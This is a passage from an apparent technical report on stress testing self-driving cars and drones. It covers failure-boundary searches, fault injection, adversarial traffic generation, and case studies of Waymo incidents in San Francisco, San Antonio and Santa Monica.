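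A second score favours pairs whose roads are similar to each other but different from those in the pairs already found. This spreads the results along the boundary. When two pairs are too close together, DeepJanus keeps the one whose roads are more alike.

Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of the steering network. They trained the weaker one on a single wavy road and the stronger one on a further 30 varied roads. They checked the failing road in each pair against American design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the simulated speed of 15 miles per hour. Only 1 of the stronger network's 142 failing roads met the guideline, by less than 5 inches, compared with 56 of the weaker network's 229.

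These counts are more useful than the total number of failures, because DeepJanus found many failures for both networks. Almost all of the stronger network's failures were on bends that a road engineer shouldn't build, while the weaker one failed on many acceptable roads and needed more training. Riccio and Tonella also measured how much the failing roads differed from a straight road, but the difference between the two averages, 57.2 and 55.6, was not statistically significant. The experiment covered only empty roads in clear weather, so it does not show how either network would handle traffic.

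### When the surrogate describes a different system

A surrogate trained on one car may be misleading about another. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) addressed this for cut-ins by correcting the surrogate with each test of the new vehicle. They report that this sped up the evaluation by a few orders of magnitude.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to problems with more variables. "Resilience" in the title refers to a testing method that adapts to different systems, not to a system's ability to recover. The surrogate is a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the opening moments of a scenario. In most tests, the program draws scenarios from their natural distribution until it finds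 one with a predicted probability of failure above 50%. In the rest (between 5% and 20% of tests in the main experiments), it uses the first scenario it draws, so it can also find failures the surrogate misses.

The two modes are for large and small test budgets:

- With many tests available, the program retrains the whole network after every 5,000.
- With few, it combines three existing surrogates and adjusts only the weight of each. It also uses importance sampling to correct for its choice of tests.

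The researchers tested the surrogates on three simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. In PredatorPrey, three agents chase a fourth, and in CoopNavi, three agents move to landmarks without colliding. Both tasks have 60 variables. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground described by 10 variables. The surrogates were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a surrogate ranks scenarios that end in failure above those that don't.

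| Surrogate | PredatorPrey | CoopNavi | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a different system | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| The same, retrained during 10,000 tests | 0.104 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| The same, retrained during 150,000 tests | 0.156 | 0.592 | 0.267 |
| Three surrogates, equal weights | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.195 |
| Three surrogates, weights adjusted over 10,000 tests | 0.146 | 0.541 | 0.223 |

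Adjusting the weights looks far better than retraining when there are only 10,000 tests, but one of the three surrogates had been trained on the system under test. The combination therefore started well ahead, scoring 0.468 in CoopNavi before any adjustment. The experiment shows that the program can identify the right surrogate if it is among the three, but a developer testing a new car can't count on having it there. Yang and colleagues say that either at least one of the three must perform well or the three must combine into a better model.

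Both modes also found failures at a higher rate than random testing, the only outside baseline. A comparison with other adaptive methods, such as that of Mullins and colleagues, would be a stronger test. Finding failures at a higher rate also doesn't guarantee a better map of the failure region. In PredatorPrey, retraining raised the proportion of flagged scenarios that ended in failure from 6% to 25%, but the surrogate then flagged only 24% of all failures, down from 56%.

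### Starting from a real flight

Realistic boundaries are easier to find if the search starts from a real event. *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) starts with the log of a real drone flight. Replaying the recorded commands in a simulator usually produces a different flight, because the simulated drone's weight and motors don't match the real one's and the log can't record every gust. Their program therefore adjusts the simulation until the simulated path matches the recorded one.

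The program then moves or resizes the obstacles to bring the drone closer to them. It might first shift an obstacle by 4 metres in each direction. If one direction makes the test harder twice in a row, the program doubles the step. If both directions make the test easier, it halves the step. In experiments, small departures from a safe flight led to unstable flying and even crashes. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation* (2025) applies this search to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and reports that a pilot phase revealed critical weaknesses.

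Each candidate still requires a full simulation, so other researchers filter them first. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, simplified a drone simulator to run about ten times faster and used the full version only to check the failures that the simplified version predicted. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a neural network to predict how close the drone will come to an obstacle. About 42% of the tests chosen this way were critical, compared with about 10% of those from the random generator that supplied the network's training data.

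### Many dimensions

With two variables, engineers can draw the boundary as a line on a chart, but each extra variable makes it harder to find. On Mullins's artificial test functions, the neighbour-based search covered the whole boundary in fewer than 1,000 tests with two variables, but needed more than 10,000 to cover 90% of it with three. In the underwater study, a million tests on a regular grid would have allowed only about two values for each of the 18 variables. Two neighbouring tests may then differ in so many ways that engineers can't tell which difference caused the failure.

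Mullins reduces the problem by estimating how strongly each variable affects the outcome and shrinking the ranges of those that have little effect. This kept the loss of precision to about 15% on a test function with up to ten irrelevant variables added, compared with about 90% without it. The method can't help when many variables matter at once.

### Results that differ between identical runs

A boundary becomes a band when the same scenario sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In Mullins's underwater simulations, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position could greatly change when it decided to return home. If a scenario fails half the time, two runs of it will have different outcomes half the time, and a program could wrongly label them a boundary pair, so engineers have to repeat both tests before they trust the pair.

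*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a later study using the drone search, ran each test nine times and collected about 5,000 flight logs. The drones showed more signs of uncertainty in the tests whose results varied, which could help engineers decide which tests to repeat. But by the same calculation as for fatal crashes, nine passes in a row give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 28%. A map of a variable system should therefore show an estimated failure probability at each point, and drawing it takes many more runs.

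### Boundaries that move with each release

If a software update cuts the car's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, the gap it needs at 10 m/s falls from 13.3 to 11.3 metres. Tests placed closely around the old boundary now all pass, so engineers have to search again for the new one. An update can also increase the gap the car needs in one range of test conditions while reducing it in the rest.

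Yang and colleagues' results give some idea of how useful an old map remains after a system changes. In PredatorPrey, the first surrogate, which came from a different version of the same agents, scored 0.081, compared with 0.151 for surrogates trained on the version under test. In CoopNavi, the scores were 0.119 and 0.668. The old surrogate lost about half its value in PredatorPrey and most of it in CoopNavi. These were simple simulated agents, and the size of the change between versions is unclear, so the figures don't predict the loss for a car.

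After the system changes, engineers can rerun the old boundary pairs as a quick check, because tests near a boundary are the most sensitive to such changes. If the passing test in a pair now fails, the boundary has moved towards milder conditions, and engineers know where to start the new search. If every pair gives the same results, the boundary has probably not moved at those points, though it may have moved elsewhere.

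## What happens when parts fail or conditions degrade?

The gap a car needs when another vehicle cuts in depends on the car's condition as well as the traffic. The car in the earlier example needed 13.3 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s on a good surface. If a fault delays its radar data by 0.3 seconds, it needs 16.3 metres, so a previously harmless cut-in at 15 metres ends in a collision.

Most such faults are too rare to wait for, so testers cause them deliberately. This is called *fault injection*, which the survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) describes as stressing a system in an unusual way to check how it reacts. Testers can change the temperature or voltage of a computer, feed distorted images to the software, or alter values inside it.

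### How testers inject a fault

1. They run the scenario without a fault, often many times, to learn how much the results vary. Engineers call these *golden runs*.
2. They choose where the fault enters. It can be a sensor, a message between two programs, a processor or the command sent to the brakes.
3. They choose what goes wrong there. Data can disappear, freeze, arrive late or take a false value.
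4. They choose when the fault starts and how long it lasts, from a single camera frame to the rest of the drive.
5. They run the scenario again with the fault and compare the result with the golden runs. Typical measurements are the closest distance to an obstacle and the distance from the centre of the lane.

*FaultGene* (2026) injects faults at several of these points while real computing hardware runs the driving software. It delays sensor data, shifts the sensors' assumed positions and angles, and flips individual bits in the processors. If a delay exceeds what the perception software can tolerate, the data count as lost.

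The way a sensor fails affects how easily software can detect the failure. In the open-source toolkit from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a camera that fails silently repeats its last good image, while a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, returns no points. An empty lidar frame is easy to detect, but a frozen camera image can look like a normal view of the road. If the camera freezes for half a second, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres with an outdated image. The toolkit offers four severity levels for most faults and leaves some frames clean before and after each burst of faults, so testers can compare healthy and faulty data.

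A system may tolerate a fault at one moment and fail at another, so injecting a fault once is weak evidence of whether the system can handle it. In one simulation in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a delay in the accelerator pedal sensor did no harm during the first 120 seconds of a drive. Between 175 and 375 seconds, the same kind of delay made the engine speed deviate unacceptably.

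A car can avoid a collision and still fail a test. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes faulty high-level commands that are safe to carry out at the time but make it impossible to finish the trip. A monitor that checks only the car's immediate safety may miss these commands.

### Measuring degradation and recovery

Three measurements describe how a system copes with a fault:

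- *Depth of degradation* is the largest loss of performance.
- *Time to a safe state* runs from the start of the fault until the system reaches a condition that it can maintain without unacceptable risk.
- *Time to recovery* runs from the start of the fault until performance is back to normal.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s when its radar freezes. It detects the fault after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² to 10 m/s, which is slow enough for its cameras to be sufficient. The radar starts working again after 20 seconds. The car checks it for 5 seconds, then accelerates at 1 m/s².

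The car's speed drops by half, so the depth of degradation is 50%. It reaches the safe speed after 5.5 seconds and its normal speed after 35 seconds. The distance it falls behind a car with no fault combines these three measurements. It loses 25 metres while braking, 195 metres at the lower speed and 50 metres while accelerating, for a total of 270 metres.

A car that never detected the frozen radar would lose no speed and would score perfectly on depth. Testers therefore also need to measure the safety margin, such as the distance ahead that the car has confirmed is clear minus the distance it needs to stop. They also have to define the safe state with other road users in mind, because a car that stops in its lane may be safe for its passengers but block an ambulance.

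### Bad values in robot software

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) is one of the broadest studies of how autonomous systems handle faulty data. Over five years, engineers at Carnegie Mellon University tested 17 systems, including robot arms, humanoid robots and unmanned vehicles for land, sea and air. They analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects.

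The team's tool sat between a system's programs and altered the messages they exchanged. Each test set one field to a given value in every message of a given type within a given time window. The values came from a list of those known to cause problems, such as infinity and "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. All other messages passed through unchanged, which kept the robot running normally enough for the test to reach faults that appear only in certain states. Of 133 bugs that the team could classify this way, 74 appeared only after other messages had started the system up or kept it running.

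One vehicle's software checked whether its speed was above a limit. When the speed was "not a number", the comparison was always false, so the vehicle kept accelerating. Another vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because its software compared a negative speed with a positive limit.

A single bad value in one field triggered 42% of the bugs. Another 22% required several bad fields in a single message. Simple checks on incoming data would have prevented most of the failures. Rejecting impossible values would have prevented 58, and checking that related values agreed would have prevented 40. No such check would have caught 14 others.

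The team found about 69% of the bugs because a program crashed or stopped responding. In one system with a written safety specification, however, 64% of the bugs violated it without causing a crash or hang, so testers who watched only for crashes would have missed them.

Hutchison and colleagues also describe a bug that could drive a robot arm into the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the report because they found the input implausible. They fixed the bug only after triggering it by accident a few weeks later and seriously damaging an expensive part of the arm. Most of the systems were prototypes, and the team did not compare its testing with other methods, so the percentages can't be applied to cars in commercial service.

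### Finding the worst moment for a fault

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu with a tool called DriveFI to find which single faults would endanger a simulated car.

Researchers first flipped random bits in the graphics processor during 2,400 simulated drives with Nvidia's software. About 1.9% of the flips corrupted a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, but the car recovered every time. Fresh sensor data soon replaced the bad values, filters smoothed out sudden changes, and small errors were harmless at most moments of a drive. Another 7.35% of the faults made the software crash or freeze. The researchers expected backup systems to handle these, but that needs to be tested separately.

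Longer faults were more dangerous. The researchers corrupted one value for 10 to 100 consecutive frames (about 1.3 to 13 seconds), and some of these runs ended in a hazard. In one run, the car braked after 30 frames of full throttle and lost the extra speed. In another, a fault of the same length came when the car had too little time left to stop.

To find the worst moments for a single fault, DriveFI used a *Bayesian network*, a model of how a value in one part of the software affects the probabilities of values elsewhere:

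1. The tool recorded a drive without faults.
2. For each frame and each possible fault, the network predicted the car's position, speed and direction one step later.
3. The tool subtracted the car's stopping distance from the clear distance around it. It kept a fault only if the result was positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.
4. The simulator ran the faults that remained.

In one example, similar to the motorway cut-in, the car was travelling at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle changed lanes in front of it, which reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the tool raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, and even full braking could no longer prevent a collision.

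With 41 types of fault and 2,400 frames, each scenario had 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all would have taken 615 days. In three city scenarios with Baidu's software, the tool selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard. These 460 fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames, many at moments when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. Simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, making the whole process at least 250 times as fast as simulating every fault. The paper reports a speedup of 3,690 times, but that figure excludes the time spent simulating the selected faults.

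Jha and colleagues contrast this with 5,000 random injections, which took several weeks and found no hazard. The comparison favours their tool, because the random set included milder faults, such as single-bit flips, and part of it tested Nvidia's software instead of Baidu's. If all 5,000 had come from the same list of faults as the tool's, about eight should have hit one of the 460. The tool also picked the worst moments and often set a value to its maximum or minimum, so the 82% isn't the chance that a real fault causes a crash.

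Nvidia's software was less vulnerable when the researchers deleted an obstacle from its picture of the road, partly because a separate neural network detected free space to drive in. The results suggest that such a network is a useful defence.

### Drones without reliable sensors

A car in trouble can stop, but a drone has to control its flight until it lands. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) notes how heavily drones depend on satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If someone jams the satellite signal, a drone can estimate its position from the inertial sensors alone, but the error grows quickly. A constant error a in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½at² after t seconds. With an error of only 0.05 m/s², the drone is 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 90 metres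 off after a minute, unless a camera or another sensor corrects it. A 10-second jamming test could therefore miss the danger.

The same paper describes an attack in which malicious messages inside the drone suspend updates from its inertial sensor. This stalls the filter that estimates the drone's motion and destabilises its flight. The operator sees nothing unusual in the data sent to the ground.

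Faults can also affect the software meant to respond to them. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) targets the failsafe routines of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, by combining simulated faults with brief voltage disturbances on real microcontrollers. It identifies short periods when a fault can interfere with the failsafe's decisions. A test that disables a sensor but leaves the failsafe intact would miss such faults.

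Military drones routinely face jamming. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, that test methods proven in civilian industries still need validation where an opponent disrupts communications. For 2026 and 2027, they propose tests under such disruption and trials of connections that resist jamming.

### A power failure in San Francisco

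On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets, some in the middle of intersections.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote helper before proceeding, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

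Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator, and the city replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Their accounts produce this timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals detected | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
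| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number | Waymo |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of incidents | SFMTA |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

Remote helpers can go from coping to failing with a modest rise in demand, which a test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal. In an invented example, 20 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after 55 minutes 550 requests are waiting and a new one takes almost 14 minutes to reach a helper.

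How severe the degradation looks depends on whose figures are used. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops, about two per car, in which a car could not proceed without outside help for two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials learned at a city hearing that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

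The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many others. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours is hard to reconcile with the car at the substation.

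The suspension at 17:55 also doesn't show how long it took to reach a safe state, because reports of blocked streets peaked afterwards. To work that out, the city would need to know where each stop happened and how long it lasted, but Waymo treats this information as confidential. Recovery took until at least the next day.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many requests they send. These changes address the backlog but would help less if cars lost contact with the helpers altogether. That is a serious possibility because the outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises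 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how operators use remote help.

### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car into a creek, and nobody was hurt, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis*.

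The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so it could have passed a test of its sensors alone. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle but not for a flood, and on faster roads the software might slow the car without stopping it. A stress test that raised the water level step by step could have shown whether the car ever stopped, and at what depth.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions narrow the operational design domain but do not change how the cars behave in water, and they depend on Waymo predicting where floods will occur. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle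 to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

### When one cause strikes everything

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts. If each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If 5% of each sensor's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 51 in a million. Tests that disable one sensor at a time would give the same results in either case.

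In San Francisco, the power failure darkened the signals, increased the demand for remote help and disrupted Waymo's depots. It also brought the city's dispatchers 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, while they also had to spend time on hold with Waymo. Anyone who treated these problems as independent would have judged it almost impossible for them all to happen on the same evening. In the flooding case, every recalled car had the same software weakness. A single storm can flood many roads at once, so adding more cars with that weakness doesn't provide a backup.

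Conditions can also interfere with one another inside a single car. Waymo issued another recall in July 2026 because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, partly because they wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A car might pass separate tests with a construction zone and a freeway hazard, but still fail when it meets both at once.

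Finding these limits requires tests in which one cause produces all its effects together. For a power failure, an operator could simulate its whole fleet, turn off traffic signals at more and more intersections, slow the mobile network and take some helpers offline until the wait for an answer exceeds a fixed limit. This would give a boundary like the one for the cut-in, measured in numbers of cars, dark signals and helpers, which would move whenever the operator added cars. SFMTA asks regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, tabletop exercises and, where a city requests them, drills on the road. An exercise could include the hotline and the depots, which a simulator of the car leaves out.

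## Which provoked failures matter on the road?

An adversary that controls the other traffic can always cause a crash. In the motorway example, a car closing on another vehicle at 10 m/s needs 8.3 metres for braking alone. If the adversary cuts in 6 metres ahead, even a car that reacted instantly could not brake in time, so engineers have no software fault to fix.

Engineers therefore have to sort the failures that a search returns, and can apply three tests:

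- *Plausibility*: could other road users really behave like this?
- *Avoidability*: could a competent driver have prevented the crash?
- *Transfer*: does the failure recur outside the simulator?

A failure that doesn't pass all three can still be useful. An unavoidable crash may show whether the car slowed down before impact, and a crash that occurs only in the simulator is a reason to correct the simulator.

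### Traffic that people might drive

Adaptive stress testing favours likely disturbances, but it often estimates their likelihood with a simple bell curve for each disturbance. Such curves don't describe how drivers respond to one another. Other methods start with recorded traffic, which is realistic at first, and alter it until the car fails.

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, altered recordings from several North American cities. For each recording, their program works as follows:

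1. It picks a vehicle near the self-driving car and changes its acceleration and steering within set limits.
2. It allows only paths that don't collide with other road users or with the path that the human driver of the recording car took.
3. It edits the recorded lidar data to show the vehicle in its new positions and removes whatever the vehicle would now hide.
4. The driving software plans the next five seconds from the edited data. The program scores the plan, mainly for collisions and for its distance from the human driver's path.
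5. A search algorithm uses the scores to choose the next change. The most efficient algorithm made 75 attempts per scenario.

Editing the lidar data lets the search find failures of perception as well as planning. In one scene, the program changed the movement of a bus, and the self-driving car then hit a pedestrian crossing the road.

After the search altered the scenes, the average share with a collision rose from 13.9% to 32.8% across four driving systems. Each system made a single plan and followed it for five seconds, whereas a car on the road would keep updating its plan. The systems also collided in 8.5% to 20.4% of the unaltered scenes, so these collision rates are too high to represent real driving. The increase is better evidence that the search made the scenes harder.

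The limits on acceleration and steering keep a vehicle's motion physically possible, but a driver might never move that way. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* with STRIVE, which adds a learned model of human driving. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict the next six seconds of every vehicle's motion from the previous two. The network represents each possible future of a vehicle as a short list of numbers, called a *latent code*, and estimates how probable each code is.

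The search changes the codes instead of the paths. The network then converts all the codes into paths together, so the vehicles respond to one another. In simplified form, the search minimises

distance to the car under test + penalty for improbable driving.

This resembles the reward in adaptive stress testing, but the probability estimates come from real traffic and depend on the road layout and what the other vehicles are doing.

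The recordings contained no collisions, however, so the network treats any path that ends in one as improbable. With a large penalty on improbable paths, Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to make any vehicle hit the car. They therefore reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to a collision. The learned model keeps the surrounding traffic realistic but barely constrains the vehicle that causes the crash, which is the one whose behaviour most needs to be plausible.

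### How researchers measured realism

Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method, similar to AdvSim, that had physical limits but no learned model. They used only scenes in which both methods caused a collision, and the car under test simply replayed its recorded path. The results for the vehicle that caused the crash were:

| Measure | Physical limits only | Learned traffic model |
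|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Scenes in which it left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Improbability score from the learned model | 962.9 | 323.4 |

The improbability score is weak evidence because STRIVE uses the same model to choose its scenes. The other three measures don't have this problem and also favour STRIVE. But they show only that its traffic is more realistic than the alternative's, and a vehicle that leaves the drivable area in about one scene in nine is not always plausible. A stronger check would compare these vehicles with real drivers in near misses, since people may drive differently just before a crash.

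Another approach is to make the adversary's aggression adjustable. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, trained a vehicle with the reward

sin α × disruption + cos α × own progress + penalties and collision term.

The vehicle earns the disruption reward by, for example, blocking the car's path or making it stop. The tester weights disruption against progress by setting an angle, α, between 0 and 90 degrees. At the lowest of the five levels tested, α is 9 degrees, which gives disruption a weight of 0.16 and progress a weight of 0.99. The weights are equal at the middle level and almost reversed at the highest.

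The researchers tested three driving programs at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Level | Rule-based program | Learned program | Learned program with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The lower levels are the most informative. Against a mild adversary, the program with memory crashed in about a quarter of runs, while the other two almost always handled it. At levels 4 and 5, all three programs crashed nearly every time, so those levels don't distinguish them. In the paper's illustrated example, the adversary lingered in the car's lane at level 4 and almost stopped there at level 5.

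Part of the jump comes from the collision term. The adversary loses a point for a collision at levels 1 and 2 but gains one at levels 3 to 5. Moving from level 2 to level 3 therefore starts rewarding the adversary for crashing, as well as making it more aggressive.

Guo and colleagues did not compare the adversary with human drivers, so a level of 3 or 4 doesn't correspond to any known kind of driving. The effect of each level also varies by location. At level 4, the rule-based program crashed in 96% of runs at the intersection but only 18% when merging. To use the levels to judge plausibility, engineers would need to find out how many real drivers behave as aggressively as each one on each type of road.

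### Crashes that a competent driver would avoid

A plausible crash may still be impossible to avoid. AdvSim guards against this by keeping the human driver's recorded path free of collisions. After each crash, STRIVE runs a second search, which holds the other vehicles to their paths and looks for a safe path for the tested car. It found one for 82.4% of crashes when the car replayed a recording and 86.8% when a rule-based planner was driving. STRIVE discards the rest. Crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind were the most likely to have no safe path.

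Both checks rely on hindsight. The safe path might require the car to swerve before the other vehicle has shown any sign of turning, which no driver would have reason to do. The checks can rule out unavoidable crashes, but they don't show that a competent driver would have avoided the others.

Testers can rely less on hindsight when judging whether a crash was avoidable if they give the same scene to another driving system. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a planner called NMP collided in 42.2% of the scenes that the search had built to make it fail, while another planner, P3, collided in 14.0% of them. P3 therefore avoided at least two-thirds of NMP's crashes, using the same kind of sensor data and no knowledge of the future. This is good evidence that most of NMP's crashes were avoidable, although neither planner could update its plan during the five seconds.

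A search can also look for avoidable crashes from the start. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward so that a crash counted as a failure only if the car had responded improperly beforehand. They defined an improper response using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules based on minimum safe distances.

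For a car approaching something stationary, the minimum distance along the road is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b),

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b how hard it must then brake. The formula assumes that the car speeds up until it responds, which is the worst case. A similar rule gives the minimum distance to the side. A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short, and the car must then respond as the rules require, for instance by braking at least as hard as b.

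With the researchers' settings for acceleration and braking, a car at 25 mph needs 9 metres if it responds instantly and about 22 metres if it takes one second. The response time therefore strongly affects which crashes count as the car's fault. The researchers set it to zero because their simulated car had no delay, and they advise industrial users to choose such values carefully.

The new reward was tested on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with 1,000 runs sampled from each trained adversary. With the basic reward, the car had done nothing improper in the most common type of failure, such as when a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car had responded improperly in every recorded crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. The new definition of failure explains why every crash involved an improper response, but the experiment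 also shows that the adversary could find such crashes. In one, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving as the pedestrian walked out in front of it.

In a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, a search using the basic reward found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian had moved too close to a stopped car. The researchers then gave extra reward for failures that differed from those already found. Pedestrians caused 15 of the 25 resulting failures, the leading car braked too little in 4, and the second car followed too closely in 6. Rewarding variety therefore uncovered some avoidable failures even without the RSS rules. The researchers left combining the two rewards for later work.

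RSS is a limited substitute for avoidability because it is applied to how the car responds once the situation is dangerous. A car that drives too fast past a row of parked vans may respond correctly when a child appears and still be unable to stop in time.

### An attentive human as the standard

Waymo's collision avoidance tests compare its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the developing conflict. The model reacts after a delay based on human behaviour. Testers run both through the same situation and compare whether each one crashes and, if so, how severely. This standard is higher than an average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone, but lower than a driver who reacts instantly.

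The motorway cut-in shows how the comparison works. Suppose the modelled human takes one second to react, while the car takes half a second, and both brake at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the human needs a gap of 18.3 metres and the car needs 13.3:

| Gap | Car under test | Modelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Avoids the collision | Hits at 6.3 m/s |
| 10 m | Hits at 6.3 m/s | Hits at 10 m/s |
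| 6 m | Hits at 9.4 m/s | Hits at 10 m/s |

The car does better at every gap, so it would pass. The crash at 10 metres may still deserve attention, because a car that reacted within 0.15 seconds would have avoided it. A human reference helps a developer decide whether a crash is acceptable, but engineers who want to improve the car also need to know what the best possible response would have achieved.

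### A child in Santa Monica

This kind of comparison was applied to a collision in January 2026. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a Waymo car with no safety operator on board struck a child in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off, less than two blocks from an elementary school. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

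Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The difference matters because a vehicle has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. If the figures are right, the car reacted well once the child appeared.

One objection is that the company under scrutiny chose the model and supplied the speeds. Another is that a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone brakes at 7 m/s² and the modelled human takes one second to react. To hit the child at 14 mph, the human must have been about 8.9 metres away when the child appeared. The other results follow from that distance:

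| Driver | Speed before braking | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | 0.7 s | Hits at 6 mph |
| Modelled human | 17 mph | 1 s | Hits at 14 mph |
| The same human, driving more slowly | 12 mph | 1 s | Stops 1.5 m short |

The braking and reaction times are assumptions, so this is not a reconstruction of the collision. It shows that driving 5 mph more slowly could have prevented a collision that reacting 0.3 seconds sooner only made less severe. A comparison that starts both drivers at the same speed leaves out the effect of driving more slowly.

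NHTSA opened an investigation into the same issue on 28 January, to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation will also cover how the car is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what it did after the impact.

A fairer reference driver would choose a speed as well as react to danger. Researchers could measure how fast careful drivers pass a school at drop-off time when parked cars block their view, and start the model at that speed. They would still have to decide which drivers count as careful, a judgement that regulators may not want to leave to the company.

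### From the simulator to the track

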